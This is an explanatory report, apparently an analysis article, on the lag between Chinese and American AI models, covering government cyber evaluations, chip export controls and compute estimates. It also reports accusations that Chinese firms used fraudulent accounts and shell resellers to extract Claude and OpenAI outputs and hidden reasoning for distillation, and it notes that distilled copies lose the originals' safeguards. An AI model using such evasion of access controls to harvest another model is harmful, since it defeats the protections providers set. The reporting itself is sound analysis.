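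DeepSeek's statement was more modest than its benchmark results. CAISI judged that the scores DeepSeek chose to report would make V4 Pro about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. DeepSeek's own estimate of the lag, in its paper, was three to six months, and CAISI measured eight. These two estimates are not far apart, since DeepSeek's would make V4 Pro equal to American models from the end of 2025 and CAISI's would make it equal to GPT-5, from August 2025.

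### Reasons to doubt CAISI, and its answers

CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to lead in AI. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, and the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said of the V4 Pro report that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and noted that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening while Artificial Analysis's index showed it steady.

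This interest doesn't obviously favour a large lag, though. Officials who oppose regulation can use a close race just as well, as David Sacks did with Kimi K3. Some of CAISI's findings were also favourable to the Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to run than an American model of similar ability, but in 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

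Political control over what CAISI publishes is a more concrete worry:

- In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as CAISI's head, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts.
- In June, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. On 30 June Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter in which he asked the White House to let the research appear.
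- CAISI did publish an assessment of a Chinese model on 17 July. But in August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that its reports no longer covered propaganda and censorship, and that its next director had resigned after three months.

This means officials can decide which results the public sees, so an unpublished evaluation might have shown a different lag. None of this is evidence that anyone altered a score.

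Outsiders also can't repeat the private tests. As of the V4 Pro report, CAISI had promised a detailed description of PortBench but had not released one. But seven of the nine benchmarks are public, as are V4 Pro's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could check most of the Chinese model's scores. The other two benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, carry 30 per cent of the weight, and making them public would destroy their value. ARC-AGI-2 is only "semi-private", since a few outside parties may have seen its questions. To guard against mistakes in its set-up, CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond.

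CAISI denies that it picked tests on which China does badly, saying it committed to the whole suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. That rules out the worst kind of cherry-picking, which is choosing tests after seeing the scores. But committing in advance doesn't make the suite neutral, because someone still had to decide that abstract puzzles deserve as much weight as all of natural science.

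CAISI's margins of 28 points may also be too narrow. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard tools for this method come from human testing, and that AI benchmarks usually involve fewer test-takers and far more questions. The abilities of AI models may also form clusters. CAISI's data fits this description, with 35 models and more than 900 tasks on five of the benchmarks alone. The margins also can't cover the effect of choosing other tests.

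### GLM-5.2, six months behind on a different suite

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, found the model about level with the six-month-old GPT-5.2. The detailed scores hardly show any improvement over V4 Pro, although the overall finding suggests a gain of two months. On the seven benchmarks outside cyber, the two Chinese models are within about two points of each other, and V4 Pro is slightly ahead on two of the benchmarks. GLM-5.2 did better on the cyber benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond, scoring 39 per cent to V4 Pro's 32.

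CAISI had meanwhile changed its tests, dropping abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects, and adding a cyber benchmark called ExploitBench. GPT-5.2 came four months after GPT-5. At the pace of late 2025, four months of American progress adds about 130 points, which doubles the odds of solving each task. GLM-5.2's scores outside cyber show little sign of such a jump over V4 Pro. Part of the drop in the estimated lag from eight months to six therefore probably comes from the change in tests rather than from Chinese progress. Committing to a set of tests in advance doesn't prevent this when the set changes between reports.

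PortBench, the private software test, again showed a larger gap than the developer had reported. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, compared with 61 for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly worse there than even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI did help GLM-5.2 in mathematics by using a prompt that Z.ai recommends, without which its scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. The effect of these few lines of instructions is larger than most of the differences between the leading models in mathematics.

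CAISI fitted cyber capability separately and found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which put GLM-5.2 only four months behind. This is the one result another government has checked.

### Britain's cyber tests

The range of four to seven months that NDTV reported comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI wanted to know how long defenders have before anyone can use, without safeguards, abilities that only closed models have today. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two ways.

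The institute's narrow tasks each test a specific skill, at levels from beginner to expert. To allow comparison with older models, it used 70 of these tasks, only eight of them at expert level, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reads the chart as placing V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would mean a lag of five to eight months (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

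The lag was longer on the cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a long series of steps on its own. On a 32-step range called The Last Ones, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag on this range must have been more than seven months. The "4 to 7 months" figure therefore describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two.

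AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks security knowledge or just the ability to sustain a long plan. If the model can't sustain a long plan, it has the same weakness that V4 Pro showed in CAISI's hard agentic tests, and that weakness matters well beyond cybersecurity.

The British figure for most of 2025 was six to ten months, so the lag in cyber appears to have shrunk by about a third. That figure comes from AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and the institute has not published the detailed results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had also put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but that range came from other organisations' data and was not specific to cyber. The narrowing is plausible, but two models are too small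 a sample to establish a trend.

The institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underrates them slightly. The results cover only cyber abilities, and the institute warns against using them to draw conclusions about other abilities. They also don't predict whether the next open-weight models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

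Those jumps explain how GLM-5.2 could be four months behind the frontier and still score far below it. It matched American models from February, just before the largest cyber advances the institute had seen. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 at 41 and Mythos Preview at 57.

### Kimi K3 and the tests since

In an early joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 averaged step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which suggests that distillation may explain such uneven results.

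These scores don't convert into months of lag, because the steps are not equal units of work. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. K3's place on the institutes' overall cyber chart is also unusually uncertain because it depends on ExploitBench alone. To compare what the models can do, the institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so those models could do more in the test than their public versions allow.

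The K3 assessment, last updated on 12 August, appears to be the latest published test of a Chinese model by either government. UK AISI had said it would run its full set of tests on K3 once the weights were out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August with its own scores on two cyber benchmarks. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model. Tom's Hardware surveyed the gap in late November using figures from Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Mozilla, which had estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind. CAISI's most recent overall lag estimate is therefore for a model from June, and Z.ai and Moonshot have both released stronger models since.

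## How a shortage of chips becomes a delay

The usual explanation for China's lag is a shortage of computing power, or compute. JPMorganChase, in *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), considers hardware the clearest American advantage.

AI companies need chips to train models, run experiments and serve users. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 100,000 H100s would need nearly five months to train Grok 4. With 10,000, training would take four years, and the model would be obsolete well before it was finished. A company with few chips therefore has to use less training compute.

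Researchers use experiments to learn which designs are worth a large training run. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could do dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A company with a few thousand chips can try far fewer ideas. Serving users also leaves fewer chips for experiments and large training runs. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, as saying in January that daily demand already took up the vast majority of compute at Chinese companies. He thought American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute.

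### How much compute each country has

Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This overstates the usefulness of chips that calculate quickly but move data in and out of memory slowly, because moving data is often the bottleneck in AI work.

| Whose compute | H100-equivalents, about the end of 2025 |
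|---|---|
| World | 17.1 million |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 12 million (71 per cent) |
| OpenAI (mostly rented from other companies) | 1.7 million |
| Chinese companies, by recorded purchases | about 0.9 million (just over 5 per cent) |
| Smuggled into China | 0.66 million (range 0.29 to 1.6 million) |

The world total comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and the five companies' share from Epoch AI. The Chinese share comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which also reports that this share has fallen over time. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggling accounts for about a third of China's total. That implies a total of roughly two million, so China as a whole had only slightly more compute than OpenAI.

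Older Epoch AI figures put China's share at 15 per cent in May 2025 and the United States' at about three-quarters. They assigned large clusters of chips to countries by location rather than by owner, so China's share didn't necessarily fall from 15 per cent to five.

Ownership figures also leave out rented chips. Chinese companies can use Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, without importing them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent commercially. That estimate covers the whole rental market, and the share Chinese companies use is much less certain.

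China's own chips add relatively little so far. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as powerful as an H100. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia this year. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told a House committee that Huawei planned to make 750,000 of one version of the Ascend 950 in 2026 (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). At half an H100 each, they would equal about 375,000 H100s, less than a quarter of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, planned to deliver 500,000 chips.

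Two bottlenecks limit China's chip production. Chinese factories can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits, so they use older equipment that spoils more chips. They also lack high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and the performance gap per chip to reach about 17.5-fold next year. Tom's Hardware lists specifications that give the same ratio, with 2 × 10^15 operations a second for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT and 35 × 10^15 for Nvidia's Rubin.

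These national totals are nearly a year old, and the countries have been adding chips at very different rates. According to Chan, four American companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned about $53 billion over three years.

### From a ratio to a number of years

A shortage of compute can be converted into a lag. Suppose the leader's training compute grows g-fold every year and is always R times the follower's. L years ago, the leader's compute was smaller than it is today by a factor of g^L. The follower is L years behind if that factor equals R:

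g^L = R, so L = ln R ÷ ln g

Epoch estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 33 times as much. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, China is about 2.2 years behind (ln 33 ÷ ln 5).

But algorithms also improve, so a company can get the same result from less compute each year. If these improvements triple the usefulness of each operation every year in both countries, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the lag falls to ln 33 ÷ ln 15, or about 1.3 years. The follower still has the same fraction of the leader's compute, but today's algorithms let it pass the leader's old models sooner.

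| Comparison | R | Lag from compute alone | Lag with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max | 33 | 26 months | 16 months |
| GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max | 4.4 | 11 months | 7 months |
| Lin's lower figure | 10 | 17 months | 10 months |
| Lin's higher figure | 100 | 34 months | 20 months |

Both growth rates are assumptions, and fivefold may be too fast. In Epoch's data, training compute grew about fourfold a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4, which would raise the 2.2 years to 2.5. OpenAI's total compute also quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

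The choice of models matters more. Epoch labels its training compute figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max "speculative", and it lists those for several other leading 2025 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as unknown. There seems to be no public estimate for Kimi K3 or Claude Fable 5, so nobody can calculate R for the best models of 2026 with any confidence.

### Why measured lags are shorter

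When Qwen3-Max came out, it scored slightly higher on the ECI than o4-mini, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. The comparison with Grok 4 implies a longer lag of 16 months, even after allowing for better algorithms.

Part of the answer is that Grok 4, the model with the most training compute, was not the best model. GPT-5 scored 2.6 ECI points higher with about an eighth of the compute. When the comparison is with GPT-5, the formula gives a lag of seven months, close to the measured one. The match could be luck, since both compute figures are speculative, but comparing the best models makes more sense than comparing those with the most compute. Compute can also be a poor guide to how two particular models compare. xAI's Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much as DeepSeek-R1 but scored slightly lower.

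Chinese companies may also train more efficiently. Chan describes several methods they rely on, such as activating only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text and using less precise number formats. But efficiency could explain the whole difference between Grok 4's 16 months and the measured five only if Alibaba got about ten times as much from each operation as xAI. An advantage that large over xAI is possible, given Grok 3's result. It's harder to believe that Chinese companies in general have one, because they publish many of their methods and American companies can adopt them.

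Diminishing returns to compute shrink the score gap but do not by themselves shorten the lag. They shorten it only if progress comes increasingly from other sources that a company with fewer chips can also use, such as algorithms or training data. Even then, algorithms alone would have to improve more than 500-fold a year to bring Grok 4's figure down to five months.

The way AI companies use compute has also changed. In pre-training, a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of text, and in post-training it learns to carry out particular tasks. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that pre-training took 67 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 7 per cent by late 2026, while post-training's share would rise from 5 to 55 per cent. The size of a company's largest pre-training run therefore predicts the quality of its model less well than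 it used to.

American companies use a great deal of compute to serve users. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. This could explain why a huge American advantage in total chips hasn't produced an equally huge lead. It can't explain the result for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, because those figures cover only training. And if Lin is right that serving users takes most of Chinese companies' compute, they have a smaller share left for research than OpenAI does.

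Copying may account for some of the rest. A company that trains on a stronger model's outputs benefits from that model's training compute without paying for it.

### Two governments limiting the same chip

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it loosened its policy on Nvidia's H200 in late 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 is similar to the H100 but has faster memory, and it has over six times the processing power of the H20, the best Nvidia chip previously approved for China.

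President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The rule followed on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026). Under it, the government would decide each licence application individually instead of presuming refusal. Nvidia could send China and Macau at most half as many chips as it sold to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory had to test them (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). By May the government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

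Beijing then became the main obstacle. It wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and had urged some of them to hold off on buying H200s. In July it was reportedly ready to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Even then, most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, reportedly had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

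In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into the mainland, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. These figures come from anonymous sources in a Reuters report, carried by Head Topics as *About 600,000 Nvidia H200 AI chips stored in Hong Kong*. If they are right, letting the chips in would have increased China's compute at the end of 2025 by nearly a third. The shortage is therefore partly Beijing's choice, though an expensive one. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier.

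Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Chinese companies can still buy weaker Nvidia products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price.

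### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, renting was the easiest way for a Chinese company to use chips it couldn't import. In May, guidance from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), had made clear that buying chips through a foreign subsidiary required an American licence. BIS extended the controls to rental with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The limit is roughly 750 H100s across linked data centres.

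That is very little for training. At the speed assumed above, 750 H100s would need about 19 months to train Qwen3-Max and a little over four months to train DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule therefore leaves room for experiments and small models, but a new flagship would need a licence or chips inside China. Data centres that already provided more compute than the rule allows have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission.

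The clearest reported delay so far began before the rule could have had much effect. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on anonymous sources, attributes the delay partly to American companies' better defences against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). One source said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

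Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the compute it trains on, mostly abroad. It released Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 six months apart, and one source said the company expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe, which the rule also covers.

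A six-month delay at Moonshot would not necessarily add six months to China's lag, because another company could release the best Chinese model in the meantime. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, which train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built from its Ascend chips.

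Suppose a nationwide chip shortage keeps Chinese training compute flat for a year while American compute grows fivefold. In the formula, R rises from 33 to 167. The lag from compute alone grows by exactly a year, but if algorithms keep improving threefold a year in both countries, the lag grows by only about seven months, from 1.3 years to 1.9. China's total access to foreign chips is unlikely to fall that far, since BIS can grant licences and smuggling continues, so seven months is closer to a bad case for China than to a prediction.

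### Do the controls hold China back?

Supporters of export controls point to how limited China's own chip production is. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that DeepSeek's researchers found Huawei's older Ascend 910C only 60 per cent as good as an H100. If China can't make enough chips, it has to do without the compute that the chips it can't buy or rent would have provided.

Critics reply that scarcity has made Chinese companies stronger. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened, and argues that the shortage probably encouraged many of the efficient designs that Chinese companies have since published. Domestic chips made up 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia held at least 90 per cent before 2023. In November 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and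 claimed that a new design made it as good as models three or four times larger.

Neither the market share nor the timing proves that the controls backfired. Chinese chips would gain market share whenever Nvidia's disappeared, even if total supply fell. China had also set a goal in 2014 of leading in chipmaking by 2030, and Beijing's refusal to let in the waiting H200s suggests that it would protect Huawei with or without American controls. The efficiency argument has a different weakness, because once a Chinese company publishes a better method, American companies can use it on many more chips.

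Chan thinks both sides are partly right, because the controls slow China in the near term but may speed up its chip industry over the longer term. He expects the gap in models to widen at first as companies switch to domestic hardware, and China to become less vulnerable later. Which effect is larger depends largely on when transformative AI arrives. If Epoch is right that Huawei will trail by three to four years until at least 2030, domestic chips won't make up for the lost Nvidia chips before then, and the controls should lengthen the lag if transformative AI arrives this decade. If it arrives in the late 2030s, the controls could either lengthen or shorten the lag.

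An early sign will be whether a Chinese company can train a leading model entirely on domestic chips. DeepSeek reportedly used Huawei chips for some of V4's training, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* notes that Huawei didn't specify which stage. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's newer ones. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

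### Electricity and researchers

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Cheap power makes it easier to run many inefficient chips in place of a few good ones. But Qian argues that electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips, and that industry uses almost two-thirds of the supply. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for instance, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI. Electricity would matter much more if Chinese chip production grew quickly while American companies struggled to get power for their data centres.

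Most Chinese AI researchers who work in the United States stay there. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research Qian cites. She puts salaries at leading Chinese laboratories at about an eighth of the American level. The chip shortage also makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to recruit, because researchers there have less compute to try out their own ideas.

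## How much of China's progress depends on copying American models

Copying may help explain why China's measured lag is shorter than its shortage of chips would suggest. American companies accuse Chinese ones of training on millions of answers from American models, and three US government agencies call this the core of how Chinese companies develop AI. The public evidence supports the weaker claim that Chinese companies have probably copied on a large scale but might still be only 9 to 14 months behind without copying.

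### Why following is easier than leading

A follower can learn from the leader what works. If the leader tries ten new designs and one succeeds, a follower that learns which one can skip the other nine, which would make up for having a tenth as much compute for experiments. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. When OpenAI released the first of its o1 models in September 2024, it hid their step-by-step reasoning, but anyone could see that training a model to reason had improved its answers. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later.

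Much of the rest is public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in 2017. A follower can also hire people who have worked for the leader, though this has probably helped China less, since most researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions stay there. In late 2022, some experts put the American lead at three years or more, according to Chow (2026) in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*. He writes that better algorithms and a strategy of "fast following" have since cut the lead to months.

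These advantages shrink as the follower gets closer, because the leader has fewer solved problems left to imitate.

### What a student model learns from its teacher

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts and saves its responses. Training then adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in those responses. In symbols, it minimises

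loss = −Σ ln p(next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where p is the student's probability for the token the teacher actually wrote. A company that owns the teacher can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to all the other tokens. An outsider usually gets only the text, which carries less information, and therefore needs more responses.

The most valuable responses include the teacher's reasoning, because they show the student how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. American companies therefore hide or summarise this reasoning. A teacher can also grade the student's work or write exercises. The student then improves by practising and can learn things the teacher never wrote out.

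In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek showed how well distillation works. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of which it had produced with R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by large-scale trial and error. This distillation was legitimate because DeepSeek owned R1 and Qwen's weights were public.

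A model trained on another model's responses learns little about subjects missing from them. If the original model refuses to write attacks on software, for example, the copy gets no examples of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the result also depends on how many responses the copier obtains and how much compute it has for training. A White House memo of April 2026 conceded that copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

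Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation can improve a student model's abilities in biology or hacking even when the responses it learns from contain little about either. Anthropic attributes this to the student picking up general reasoning, which helps with almost everything, and says that the original model's safeguards do not carry over.

### What the American companies allege

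OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. According to Just Security, it told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek.

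By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies. The table gives its figures for five of them. The daily averages assume activity throughout each period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
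| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought recorded conversations from resellers and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The totals are much higher than in February, but this may be because Anthropic has become better at detecting and attributing the traffic.

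Even Alibaba's total is small compared with the data used in a full training run. If its 151 million responses averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 50 times as many. Distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training, but it could save a lot of post-training, which now takes a large share of American companies' compute.

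Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, presented the answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. It accuses DeepSeek of something similar. If this is true, some tests run through the Chinese companies' own services may have measured Claude rather than their own models. This couldn't have affected CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers.

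In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the agencies' view that distillation is "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies also noted that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million excluded data obtained this way. They thought the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not claim that Beijing had ordered them.

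OpenAI followed on 30 September. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found a network of over 15,000 users extracting its models' hidden reasoning in July, and traced a significant part of the activity to people linked to Moonshot.

### The Chinese answers, and what outsiders can check

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). Other leading Chinese laboratories have denied that their progress came from copying, but none of the six companies in the September advisory responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has used the issue of distillation to unite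 Congress and the administration behind its existing plans.

Distillation is controversial only when it is used to copy a competitor's model secretly and without permission. American companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has praised legitimate distillation.

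Chinese companies probably harvested the outputs of American models on a large scale, though this hasn't been proven publicly. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the same methods, and three agencies have endorsed the accusation. But the agencies may have relied partly on data from Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody has published the server logs. Both companies also compete with the ones they accuse, and Anthropic campaigns for export controls.

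It is much less certain how much the copying improved any particular model. On 22 July Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. ASCII's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026), a Japanese report, mentions doubts that this was possible in the 15 days between Fable's public release on 1 July and K3's launch. Epoch AI dates Fable 5 to June, which would allow more time. Copiers can also move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

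Anthropic's later account supports the charge that Moonshot trained on Claude, but not Kratsios's claim about Fable. Anthropic says Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu.

K3 also sometimes calls itself Claude. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it did so in a significant share of responses. A model trained on Claude's outputs would be expected to do this, but a model could also pick up the habit from Claude conversations that people have posted online. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence. Alibaba, one of the accused companies, owns Shen's newspaper,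 the South China Morning Post.

### Anthropic's defences and DeepSeek's nine months

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut distillers' extraction of Claude's reasoning by 90 to 99 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The safeguards stop reasoning data from moving between accounts and block requests that look like extraction attempts. Anthropic also bans or limits repeat offenders and charges them for blocked requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

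These are Anthropic's own measurements. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that the company admits it doesn't know how long the defences will hold. The measurements also cover only Claude. Later in October, the technology publication The Information reported, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Copying from all American models may therefore have fallen by much less than 90 per cent.

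Chinese developers seem to find copying harder. SBS's *“우리는 끝났다”…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a Korean summary of another report by The Information, says employees consider it nearly impossible to get the full reasoning of the best American models. One workaround is to have an American model criticise a Chinese model's answers and suggest corrections.

The same report contains the only public estimate of how much copying helps. According to one source, people inside DeepSeek calculated that the company's lag behind the best American models would grow from between three and six months to nine months if American companies blocked distillation completely. The nine-month gap in the Tom's Hardware headline comes from this estimate.

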